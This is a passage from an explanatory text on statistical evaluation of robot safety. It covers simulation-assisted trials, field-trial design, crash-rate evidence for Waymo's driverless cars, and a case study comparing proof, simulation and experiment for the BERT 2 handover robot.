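In the first row, the variances suggest that simulation could save nearly half of the real trials. The actual saving was smaller, probably because SureSim's intervals are more conservative than those based on standard errors. SureSim's intervals are guaranteed to hold for any number of trials, whereas the standard-error calculation is an approximation that can fail with small samples.

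The third row matters most for a robot that is nearly ready for use. Without the hardest starting position, π0 averaged 98% on the real arm, which left little variation to predict. If a robot succeeds 98% of the time, a simulator used at full strength helps only if it disagrees with the real robot in fewer than about 2% of cases. Simulation therefore saves more real trials on a mediocre robot than on a good one, whose rare failures need the methods in the next section.

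The experiment also departed from random sampling. The further simulations used objects from an existing repository, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models was available. Badithela and colleagues removed the objects with no real counterpart, but some differences may have remained. In the second test, π0 averaged 0.82 in simulation on the real objects' models and 0.77 on the repository's. That gap lowers the estimate to about 0.78, although the average real score was 0.825. If the repository's objects are harder, the estimate describes a different set of objects from those used in the real trials. The intervals in the table are narrower, but that doesn't show that they contain the true success rate.

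### A dangerous case inside a good average

An overall rate of 82% may combine excellent performance in most places with terrible performance in one. The 14 disagreements in the hospital example could have arisen like this:

| Place | Pairs | Real successes | Simulated successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open corridors | 50 | 44 (88%) | 34 (68%) |
| Glass doors | 10 | 4 (40%) | 8 (80%) |

The overall correction is still plus 10 points. If the engineers add it to the simulated rate at glass doors, they get 90%, which is 50 points above the real result there. The simulator underestimates success in open corridors and greatly overestimates it at glass doors, and the average correction hides the second error. A hospital that saw only the overall estimate would have no reason to keep the robot away from the doors.

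One remedy is to estimate each scenario separately, using only its own pairs. At glass doors, subtracting 40 points brings the estimated success rate back to 40%, but with only ten real trials, the 95% interval runs from 12% to 74%. The differences between paired simulated and real results vary as much as the real results themselves (both variances are 0.24), so even unlimited simulations, used at full strength, would not narrow the interval.

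Engineers can also let related scenarios share a correction, for instance by assuming that the simulator is equally wrong at glass doors and at mirrored lifts. This narrows the intervals but makes them misleading if the assumption is false. A less risky compromise, which Song and colleagues include in their review, is to choose the simulator's weight separately for each group of cases, so that engineers can rely on it in corridors and largely ignore it near glass.

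It is better to choose the scenarios before the trials and run enough trials in each. The engineers in the example could run 30 pairs in each place, instead of 50 in one and ten in the other, then weight the two results by how often the robot goes to each place. That makes the overall estimate slightly less precise but the estimate for glass doors much more precise. If they divide the results into groups only after the trials, one group may look alarming by chance, since the worst of twenty small groups will usually look bad.

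*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares methods for choosing each real trial based on earlier results, with a limit of 100 trials. It varies the camera viewpoint, table height and object position. It aims to estimate one policy's performance over a fixed set of conditions, so someone still has to make sure the set includes the dangerous ones.

### Stopping early

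With ordinary statistical tests, stopping as soon as the answer seems clear raises the error rate. Suppose a hospital wants evidence that a robot succeeds more than 80% of the time. It could require 14 successes in 14 trials, or at least 21 in 22. A robot with a success rate of exactly 80% would pass the first test 4.4% of the time and the second 4.8% of the time. But an evaluator who checks after 14 trials and, if the robot hasn't passed, continues to 22 and checks again will wrongly pass it about 7% of the time, and every further check adds to the risk.

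A sequential test allows for repeated checks. One kind works like a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that the robot's rate is above 80%. Each success multiplies the money by 1.1875 and each failure multiplies it by 0.25. If the true rate is 80%, the bet is fair:

0.8 × 1.1875 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 1

If the rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. In a fair or losing game, the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check after every trial and stop as soon as the gambler's total reaches £20, with at most a 5% chance of passing a robot that should fail.

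A robot that never fails passes this test after 18 trials, and one early failure extends it to 27. The fixed test needed only 14 trials, but a robot with a true success rate of 95% would fail it about half the time, and the evaluator couldn't then simply add more trials. This test needs at least four more trials to pass a robot, but it lets the evaluator continue after an early failure.

Most of this work in robotics compares policies. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a sequential test for deciding which of two policies succeeds more often, and *AnyRank* (2026) extends the approach to ranking several. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that sequential tests needed 25% to 35% fewer simulated runs than tests of a fixed size, and that scoring partial progress could save more. Abuelsamen cites a comparison that took 80 trials with pass-or-fail results but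 only 18 with a continuous score. Partial credit helps identify the better policy quickly, but a hospital should still ask for the success rate, because a robot that drops a cup nine-tenths of the way to its destination has failed to deliver it.

*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines sequential testing with simulation for a single robot. The method produces a confidence sequence, an interval that engineers can update after every real trial and that remains valid whenever they stop. An evaluator who stops when the observed success rate is high shouldn't report an ordinary interval, because it will tend to be too optimistic. The paper's examples use synthetic data, so the method's benefit on a physical robot is still unclear.

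### When future conditions differ

All these intervals describe the environments that the engineers sampled. *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026) shows how little they may say about others. One policy, trained on 1,000 real demonstrations, controlled a robot hand that handled objects on a moving belt. It succeeded in all 24 trials under familiar conditions, which gives a 95% interval of 86% to 100%. The researchers then tried conditions that the demonstrations hadn't covered:

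| Condition | Successes |
|---|---|
| Red lighting | 8 of 8 |
| Faster belt | 6 of 8 |
| New objects | 3 of 9 |
| All three changes together | 0 of 1 |

The policy succeeded in 17 of these 26 trials, or 65%, which is far below the lower limit of the first interval. The statistics were sound, but the interval did not apply to new objects.

If only the mix of conditions changes, engineers can recalculate the expected success rate. If half of the objects on the belt were new, for example, it would be about 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 33%, or 67%, with a wide margin of error because there were only nine trials. This is another reason to keep results separate by scenario. The recalculation doesn't work if the robot's success rate within a scenario changes, or if a scenario appears that nobody sampled.

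According to Song and colleagues, the assumption that the measured cases represent the rest is largely untestable from the data and should be justified by the design of the study. For a hospital delivery robot, engineers could draw the trials at random from a full month's orders, including nights and weekends, rather than from one morning's. They also have to keep deliveries that are hard to set up, such as one through a crowded corridor. If they drop those, the remaining cases are no longer a random sample.

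The engineers can repeat the exercise later to see whether the estimate still holds, but small samples make this a weak check. Suppose the robot succeeds in 42 of 60 random real trials (70%) the following month, down from the earlier estimate of 82%. Even if nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in nine. The engineers could also simulate the new month's deliveries, which would reveal a shift towards deliveries that the robot often fails in simulation. But a new floor polish that the simulator doesn't model would leave the simulated average unchanged, so they would need more real trials to detect its effect.

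## Running field trials and judging how many are enough

Some problems appear only when a physical robot is operating, such as a wheel that comes loose or a floor polish that nobody included in the simulator. Field trials can reveal these problems, but the results are easy to misread unless the engineers decide a few things before the first trial.

### Planning the trial

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether a delivery robot may work unaccompanied. The trial plan starts by defining the operating domain, which might be the corridors and lifts of two storeys, at any hour, on dry floors, at up to 0.8 metres per second. Without a written definition, the supplier can dismiss a collision at the main entrance as misuse, or present a thousand trips along one quiet corridor as evidence about the whole building.

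The hospital should also decide in advance what counts as a success and what will stop the trial. A trip might count as a success if the robot delivers the right item within ten minutes without touching anyone. The trial might stop after any injury, or the second time the emergency brake responds late. People who choose these criteria after seeing the results can nearly always find a definition under which the robot passed.

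Staff should pick the starting place, time of day and load at random, because when they choose for themselves they tend to start the robot where it usually does well. Rare dangers need separate staged tests with a dummy.

Since the robot's own log leaves out whatever its sensors missed, the measurements should come from separate ones, such as ceiling cameras.

The team should log every intervention, such as a nurse moving a chair out of the way or a remote operator picking a new route, along with what the robot was about to do. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records of a safety monitor that can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. If the records don't distinguish these two failures, an assessor can end up dangerously optimistic even while trying to interpret the log cautiously.

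### From a closed site to unsupervised work

Developers usually widen a trial in stages, because each stage exposes people to more risk.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Closed site, with dummies and staff | Braking, and responses to staged dangers | How patients and visitors behave |
| Real corridors, with a supervisor | Effects of real floors, crowds and glass, and how often someone has to step in | What would have happened without the supervisor |
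| Real corridors, unsupervised, with few robots and limited hours | How often the robot hurts people or gets stuck when nobody is watching over it | Rare events, and conditions outside those hours |

Results from the supervised stage are the easiest to misinterpret. Suppose the robot would hit someone once in 500 trips on its own, and the supervisor prevents 19 out of 20 of these collisions. The supervised robot then hits someone only once in 10,000 trips, and removing the supervisor makes collisions 20 times as common.

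Counting interventions helps, but the count doesn't measure safety. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that supervisors of self-driving cars sometimes take over needlessly, and sometimes miss a danger that passes without harm. As the software improves, supervisors may also trust it more and pay less attention. A falling number of takeovers could therefore mean that the car is safer or that the supervisor is less attentive. A company that advertises its takeover rate also has a reason to discourage takeovers.

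When a supervisor intervenes during a trial, a simulation can estimate what would have happened otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators on board and includes simulated collisions along with real ones. The simulated outcomes depend on assumptions about how other people would have reacted. A cautious hospital could count every intervention as a failure unless the simulation clearly shows that it was unnecessary.

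A supervised safety record may be a poor guide to driverless performance, as crash rates from San Francisco show. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports 15.7 crashes per million miles for supervised test cars and 14.1 for driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. Driverless cars from Cruise, which General Motors owned, had 58.6 in a pilot and 63.9 in wider deployment. The comparison is rough, because the supervised figure combines several companies and each driverless figure comes from less than a million miles, but nobody could have predicted Cruise's rate from the supervised average.

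### What a clean record proves

As with random simulated runs, the chance of n independent trips without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the fraction of trips in which the robot injures someone. The highest rate that fits a clean record reasonably well is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.00. After 10,000 trips without an injury, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a robot making 50 trips a day would hurt someone about every 67 days.

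This doesn't mean that the robot has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on what else the hospital knows about the robot.

The formula also assumes that the trips are independent tests. If the robot repeats the same route every night through the same empty corridor, 10,000 trips may contain little more information than a few dozen. In the extreme case where all the trips within each batch of 100 have the same result, the 10,000 trips amount to 100 tests, and the limit rises from 0.03% to 3%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that assuming independence only sometimes gives cautious conclusions.

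The bound can also guide how fast to widen a trial. After 1,000 clean trips, the injury rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. If the hospital then allowed 10,000 more trips before its next review, it might expect up to 30 injuries, compared with 0.3 if it allowed only 100. Salako and Muhammad describe a more refined method, confidence bootstrapping, in which the developer uses the safe operation so far to predict the risk for the next period.

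In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) defend releasing a car whose expected safety is acceptable, even if the uncertainty is still large, if feedback after release reduces it quickly. That seems reasonable when the alternative is never releasing anything, but in the meantime people in the corridor bear the risk without having been asked.

### How many miles for a car

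*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applies the same reasoning to road deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 3.00/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

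That distance is the minimum, because any death increases it. Keeping the same confidence level means replacing 3.00 with 4.74 after one failure, 6.30 after two and 7.75 after three. The table applies these numbers to cars and to a hospital robot for which fewer than 1 trip in 10,000 may injure someone.

| Failures during the trial | Miles to match human drivers on deaths | Trips for the hospital robot |
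|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 30,000 |
| 1 | 435 million | 47,000 |
| 2 | 578 million | 63,000 |
| 3 | 711 million | 78,000 |

It takes much longer to show that a car is slightly better than human drivers. If H is the human death rate and λ the car's true rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the distance is

n = λ(1.645 + 0.842)²/(H − λ)²

The two numbers in the first bracket set the confidence at 95% and the chance of detecting a real improvement at 80%. A car that is 20% better than humans would need about 11 billion test miles, and one that is 5% better would need 215 billion, because the formula divides by the square of the difference H − λ.

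A large improvement is easier to demonstrate. If a fleet's true death rate were 80% below that of human drivers, it would have about an 87% chance of causing no more than two deaths in 578 million miles, few enough to show that it is safer than human drivers. Testing injury rates also takes fewer miles because injuries are more common than deaths. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that a fleet at least matches human drivers.

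Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers of self-driving cars could not drive enough miles to prove their cars' safety before releasing them. Waymo has since driven nearly 275 million miles without a human driver, but it drove them after release, in cities where it runs a taxi service.

### Waymo's injury record

Waymo's *Safety Impact* compares the crash rate over 271.3 million driverless miles, through June 2026, with that of human drivers in the same parts of five American urban areas. The rates are in crashes per million miles and include all crashes regardless of fault.

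| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's crash counts come from reports it must file with the federal road safety agency. The human crash rates come from police records and estimates of local traffic, leaving out freeways. Waymo gives more weight to districts where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes.

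Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo does not apply this correction to the airbag figures. The injury benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo's cars to be no safer than human drivers.

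In *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They discarded 78% as too minor. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, the remaining Waymo crashes were 68% less frequent than human drivers' police-reported crashes, and those with injuries were 81% less frequent. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 3% more in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes. The study is independent, but it relies on Waymo's own mileage and crash descriptions.

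Some of the reduction in injuries has little to do with driving, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes from every company that files federal reports. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of those with human drivers, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had a passenger. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the difference. They can't explain the airbag result, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

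Critics also object that the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and many old cars. Some critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo partly answers this by citing an insurance study it carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Compared with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Sober, attentive drivers in new cars would be a harder benchmark still, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

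The average also hides differences between kinds of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. In most rear-end crashes, another vehicle hits the Waymo from behind. Teoh and colleagues found 13 two-vehicle crashes of this kind and only two in which the Waymo hit the car in front.

Driving on real roads also tests the hardware. The newsletter Understanding AI examined Waymo's 45 most serious crashes over several months in 2025. The crash that was arguably most clearly Waymo's fault happened when a wheel came off, a mechanical failure that no test of the driving software would have found.

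There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the average driver on the same streets. This evidence doesn't extend to other companies, snow or freeways. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 because of problems at construction sites.

### Why the record on deaths is still unclear

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in deaths, so it reports deaths only together with serious injuries. It has driven close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news report on the federal records, describes a fatal crash in September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove away. The Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but human benchmarks also include such crashes.

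In the IIHS data, human-driven vehicles were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so by a rough calculation they would have been in about six over Waymo's distance. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, so between one and three were probably fatal, unless some police reports were still missing. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, they would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time and no more than one about 2% of the time, so whether the record looks convincing depends on a difference of two crashes.

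The 95% reduction in the combined category makes it likely that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths too. But a car could avoid most ordinary crashes and still have a rare fault that kills people, and that fault might not appear in the statistics for several hundred million more miles.

### Evidence for other robots

Delivery, warehouse, farm and humanoid robots have no public record of comparable size. The federal reporting order covers vehicles on public roads, so it doesn't apply when a hospital robot runs over a visitor's foot. American employers must report deaths and hospital admissions caused by accidents at work, which provides some information about warehouses, but they don't report how many hours the robots worked, so nobody can calculate an injury rate. Cars have a similar problem. Teoh and colleagues had to leave Waymo's competitors out of their comparison of crash rates because those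 companies publish little or no mileage.

Most public experiments on other robots are far too small to supply the missing evidence. After 18 episodes without a collision, the shielded robot described earlier could still collide in up to 15% of episodes. News reports on hospital robots usually give the number of hospitals that have them, which is evidence that customers are willing to pay for the robots but not that the robots are safe.

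A supplier that wanted to publish better evidence would also have to choose what to divide its incident count by. Miles suit cars because cars are nearly always near other people. A farm robot may work all season without meeting anyone, and a warehouse robot may work only behind a fence, so a clean record for either is weak evidence of what would happen if someone stepped in front of it. Hours spent within a few metres of a person would be more useful. For a humanoid, the supplier should also count falls when nobody was nearby, since the same fall could injure a child in a kitchen.

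### When the software changes

Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software and hardware. The company groups them because dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and it assesses each new release separately before putting it on the road. The 82% figure is therefore an average over several years, and the version driving today could be better or worse.

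*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) sets out the strictest view, that a trial supports a claim only about the version tested and every new version needs some road testing of its own. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to other engineers, Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly warns that every update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate earlier experience. Taken literally, this would mean that a supplier with weekly updates could never accumulate more than a week of evidence. Ignoring the problem would be worse, because one bad update can undo years of improvement.

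Zhao and colleagues offer a compromise called conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian methods start with a degree of belief and revise it as evidence arrives. Normally the assessor must state a probability for every possible failure rate, which is more than anyone knows. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method then uses the full set of probabilities that fits them and gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

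Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any road test, that a single version of a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The assessor then needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% sure that this version is at least as safe as humans. If the assessor is only 10% sure at the start, the test needs 476 million miles.

For an update, the assessor must also say how likely the new version is to be no worse than the old one. The table shows how much more driving the new version then needs if the old one has covered 69 million miles without a death. The last column applies the same formula to a hospital robot whose old version made 830 trips without an injury. Injuries must occur on fewer than 1 trip in 1,000, and the assessor began 90% sure that the robot's injury rate was no higher than 1 in 10,000 trips.

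| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles for the car | Further clean trips for the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | about 240 |
| 80% | 170 million | about 2,200 |

A small doubt about an update adds many test miles, because the old version's clean trips are evidence that the old version was safe but don't show that the update broke nothing. With 80% confidence that the update is no worse, the new car needs more miles than the 69 million the old one needed from scratch. Zhao and colleagues explain that the old version's assessment started from a strong belief in its safety, whereas the new version's starts from a weaker belief that it is no worse than the old one.

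*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies a similar method to an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving. In its example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer scenarios. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

The weakness of the approach is that somebody has to supply the initial beliefs, and a supplier eager to release an update has an incentive to choose 99%. A long run of improvements doesn't justify that figure because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, reliability can improve overall even if individual updates reduce it. Rerunning old failures in simulation could support it better, as could a simple braking system that the update didn't change and engineers have verified separately. The hospital can also ask for the supplier's history. If two of its last 20 updates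 made the robot less safe, 90% would be a more realistic starting point, and the new version would need about 1,400 clean trips instead of 240.

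## One handover task checked by proof, simulation and experiment

A proof, a set of simulated runs and a field trial of the same robot may give three different results. Webster and colleagues had this problem with BERT 2, a humanoid upper body at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and published every step they took to resolve it.

The robot BERT 2 helps a person to assemble a table, and the study covers the handover of a part. The robot picks up the part, holds it out and says that it is ready. The person replies that they are too, looks at the part and pulls gently. A motion-tracking system estimates whether the person is looking at the part and whether their hand is on it, and small movements of the robot's fingers show whether anyone is pulling. The robot should let go only if gaze, hand position and grip pressure are all correct.

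The main requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed for factory use, or at least 60% for research. Webster and colleagues applied both figures only to what they called the typical use case, in which the person knows the robot and wants the handover to work.

### Three different success rates

The researchers began with a formal model in PRISM, a program for probabilistic model checking. Nobody had measured the sensors' accuracy, so they guessed that each reading would be right 95% of the time. The modelled person always looked, held and pulled correctly. PRISM calculated a success rate of more than 99.999%.

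Next they ran the robot's actual control code in a physics simulator. In early runs, the object sometimes fell out of the robot's hand, which the formal model didn't allow for. The monitor could have missed these failures too, because it began checking only when all three sensor conditions were met. They rewrote the monitor to start when the robot grasped the object. The robot then succeeded in 80 of 100 simulated handovers and dropped the object in the other 20.

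To test whether it dropped the object as often as the simulated robot did, the real robot grasped and carried the object 100 times with nobody to receive it. It dropped the object three times, so the simulator's drop rate was far too high.

Finally, ten volunteers each practised until they had succeeded three times in a row, then attempted ten handovers. Eight were roboticists, robotics students or a robotics entrepreneur. The volunteers completed 88 of the 100 handovers. In the 12 failures, the robot dropped the object twice, failed to detect the person's pull seven times and lost track of the hand's position on the object three times.

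The first simulator's failures were all drops, while ten of the 12 real failures were sensor errors that never occurred in the simulation. An engineer who compared only the success rates might still have approved the simulator, because chance could explain the eight-point gap between its 80% and the real result. Two sets of 100 runs with the same true success rate would differ by at least that much about one time in eight.

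### Tuning the simulator

Webster and colleagues replaced the simulator's placeholder values for weight, materials and joint limits with more realistic ones, which made drops much rarer. The real motion tracker had occasionally confused the object's position with another point, so they made the simulated tracker do the same in 3.1% of readings.

The missed pulls were harder to reproduce. Judging by the video and sensor logs, the robot seemed to miss a pull when a volunteer pulled more gently than usual, but nobody had recorded the forces. The researchers therefore lowered the weakest simulated pull by trial and error, from 5 newtons to 1 newton, until the simulated robot missed about as many pulls as the real one. They then ran 500 handovers.

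| | First simulation | Volunteers | Tuned simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful handovers | 80% | 88% | 87.8% |
| Dropped object | 20% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Missed pull | 0% | 7.1% | 6.5% |
| Wrong hand position | 0% | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| Software crash | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |

(The rates for the two sensor errors leave out handovers that had already failed.)

The crash happened once, when the control code could not connect to the motion-planning software in time and had no routine for handling that failure. If the real robot crashes equally often, there is an 82% chance that 100 trials would not reveal the fault. The crash may also be an artefact of the simulation, which leaves the computer less time to run other software. Webster and colleagues cautiously treated the fault as real. A programmer would want to fix it either way, because an unhandled error could leave the robot holding an object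 in front of someone, with no instructions for what to do next.

### Why measured error rates left the proof unchanged

The researchers then put the measured sensor error rates into the formal model. The success rate stayed above 99.999%, although they might have expected it to fall towards 88%.

The modelled robot could keep taking readings until all the sensor readings were correct or 100 seconds had passed. If at least one sensor is wrong in 10% of attempts, and errors are independent between attempts, the chance of five failed attempts in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Even a fairly bad sensor therefore hardly affects the result when the robot can retry that many times.

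But the measured 7.1% was the share of whole handovers in which the robot missed the pull. The formal model applied that rate to each sensor reading, which gave the simulated sensors extra chances, not seen in the volunteers' handovers, to detect the pull. The errors were probably not independent, because if someone pulls too gently for the robot to detect, a second reading will probably miss the pull too.

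Webster and colleagues changed the model so that each sensor took one reading per handover, then added the other faults:

| Change to the formal model | Calculated success rate |
|---|---|
| Guessed sensor error rates | over 99.999% |
| Measured sensor error rates | over 99.999% |
| One reading per sensor in each handover | 90.0% |
| Robot drops 2% of objects | 88.2% |
| Software crashes in 0.2% of handovers | 88.0% |

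PRISM calculated the right answer every time for the model it was given. The mistake was in what one number was taken to mean, so checking the calculation more carefully would not have revealed it. It was discovered only because there was a real success rate to compare with.

### How much the final agreement is worth

The final success rate was 88.0% in the formal model, 87.8% in simulation and 88.0% in the trials. The paper gives the average as 87.9% ± 0.1% and argues that the agreement makes the experimental result more trustworthy.

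The final formal model has 15,623 states, but its success rate comes down to one line of arithmetic:

(1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880

The first three factors come from the volunteers' handovers. Multiplying them gives 88.2%, slightly more than the observed 88%, because the model treats the two sensor errors as independent, so both can occur in the same handover. If the volunteers had completed 70 handovers instead, the same procedure would have given roughly 70%. The last factor, the software crash, never occurred in the trials, so including it brought the model closer to the observed result only by luck.

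The simulator's results could have differed from the real ones in more ways, because its failures had to come from the movement of simulated objects. If no plausible weights and forces had reproduced the real failures, the researchers would have learned that something important was missing. But they adjusted the simulator until its failure rates resembled the real ones. Choosing a model's settings to match known results is called calibration. Independent confirmation requires the model to predict results that nobody used to set it up. Only the study's first two figures for the handover success rate, over 99.999% and 80%, were real predictions, and both had the wrong causes of failure.

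The close match is also partly luck. Even with a perfect simulator, the rates from 500 simulated handovers and 100 real ones would typically differ by about three percentage points. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the match in the overall rate makes the simulator look slightly more accurate than it is.

The ±0.1% measures how closely the three numbers agree with each other, not how close they are to the true value. The 95% interval for 88 successes in 100 trials runs from about 80% to 94%. This is above the research target and below the factory target, so BERT 2 seems good enough for research but not for a factory.

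Even that interval may be too narrow, because it treats the 100 handovers as independent. One volunteer had four of the 12 failures and four volunteers had none. The researchers found no significant effect of robotics experience or of practice during the trials, but some people may pull more gently than others. An interval calculated from the ten volunteers' individual scores runs from about 78% to 98%, which includes the factory target of 95%. The robot clearly meets the 60% requirement. It probably misses the 95% one, but ten people are too few to be sure.

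Webster and colleagues also discuss what to do if the three methods never converge. If the methods give reliability figures of 92%, 93% and 98%, an engineer could report that the robot is at least 92% reliable. This is risky if the figures come from small samples.

They learned more from the disagreements between the methods than from the final match, because the disagreements led them to discover the dropped objects, a monitor that started too late and a misused error rate. The calibrated model is also useful for planning repairs. Once PRISM has built the model, it can calculate a new success rate in under a tenth of a second, while 500 simulated handovers take nearly ten hours if run one after another. For instance, if the engineers could eliminate missed pulls, the formula above would give a success rate of 94.8%, still just short of the factory target, so they would also have to reduce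 another kind of failure.

### Nobody was ever unready

Webster and colleagues checked the other seven requirements without trying to make the methods agree. The table shows how many runs passed out of those in which the monitor could reach a verdict.

| Requirement | Formal model | Simulation | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the person is not ready, do not hand over | Always met | 53 of 53 | Never triggered |
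| If the person is ready, hand over | 88.0% | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
| Reach a decision within a time limit | Always met | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
| Always release, refuse or time out | 99.8% | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
| Do not close the hand when the person is too close | Not modelled | 500 of 500 | 25 of 25 |
| Start at restricted speed | Not modelled | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
| Move the hand slower than 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | Not modelled | Never triggered | 90 of 90 |

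The first row is the most worrying, because a robot that lets go too early could drop a table leg on someone's foot. Every volunteer was ready in every trial, so the trials provide no evidence about whether the robot would let go before a person is ready.

In all 53 simulated passes, the person was ready but a sensor wrongly reported otherwise, and the robot kept hold of the object. The monitor counted these runs as passes because it defined "ready" as all three sensors reporting the right conditions. The runs show that the control code follows its sensor readings, but they don't show what happens when someone looks away and the sensors miss it.

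The formal proof has the same weakness. Its modelled person never became distracted, and the researchers had set the rate of false "ready" readings to zero because the trials had produced none. The trials couldn't have produced any, because everyone in them was ready. So two of the three methods gave a perfect result for a requirement that none of them had tested with an unready person. Comparing the methods could not expose the problem, because all three relied on the same assumption about people.

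The simulation never triggered the last requirement because the simulated robot and person stayed more than 10 centimetres apart, whereas real people came closer. The robot passed all 90 of the real handovers that the monitor could check, but the distances and speeds came from the robot's own sensors rather than independent ones.

The restricted-speed requirement produced a more useful comparison. The real robot broke it in 20 of 98 trials (20%), and the simulated robot broke it in 63 of 500 (13%). The paper's text gives 78 violations for the real robot, but that is the number of passes. Nobody had tuned the simulator to match these violations, so this is the closest the study comes to an independent test. In both the trials and the simulation, the robot moved too fast during some resets, which the engineers need to fix. A difference this large between the two rates would arise by chance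 only about one time in twenty, so the simulator probably underestimates how often the fault occurs, even though its overall success rate matched the trials almost exactly.

### Designing a fresh test

To confirm the tuned models, the engineers would have to stop changing them, write down their predictions and then collect new data. When developers claim that a robot can take on a given level of responsibility, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) recommends that they fix the conditions in advance, report how much human help the robot received, and treat simulation as "a screen rather than a verdict".

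For BERT 2, the predictions should cover each kind of failure as well as the total, and include cases where the models could easily be wrong. The tuned simulator reproduces missed pulls because some of its simulated people pull with as little as 1 newton. A simulator with stronger people and a less sensitive hand could produce the same 7%, but its predictions for a frail person would be different. The engineers could recruit people with weak grips, measure their pulls with a force sensor, and see which simulator predicts their failures better.

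If better finger sensors eliminated missed pulls, the formal model would predict 94.8%, and another trial with new volunteers could test that prediction.

Most of the volunteers should be people who don't build robots. About 160 independent handovers would give a margin of error of roughly five points either way if the success rate is near 88%. Having 160 people attempt one handover each would be better than having 16 attempt ten each, because people differ. Some volunteers should follow instructions to look away, let go or hesitate, with a soft object instead of the table leg. Cameras that the robot doesn't use should record what the volunteers do.

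Even a well-designed test can detect only fairly large errors in the simulator. *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (2025) measured how well the same locomotion algorithm performed in simulation and on hardware. Each estimate was within 0.078 of the true value, with 95% confidence. The paper found a clear discrepancy, but with margins of that size, a difference of 0.156 or less could be due to estimation error alone.

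### The same approach on other robots

In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to five small robots that fetch items in a cloakroom. The robots must never enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and only one at a time may enter an amber zone around it. The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator and ten in a detailed one that used the same code as the real robots. They built their formal models from the simulated data, then ran five trials with real robots, using external cameras to track them.

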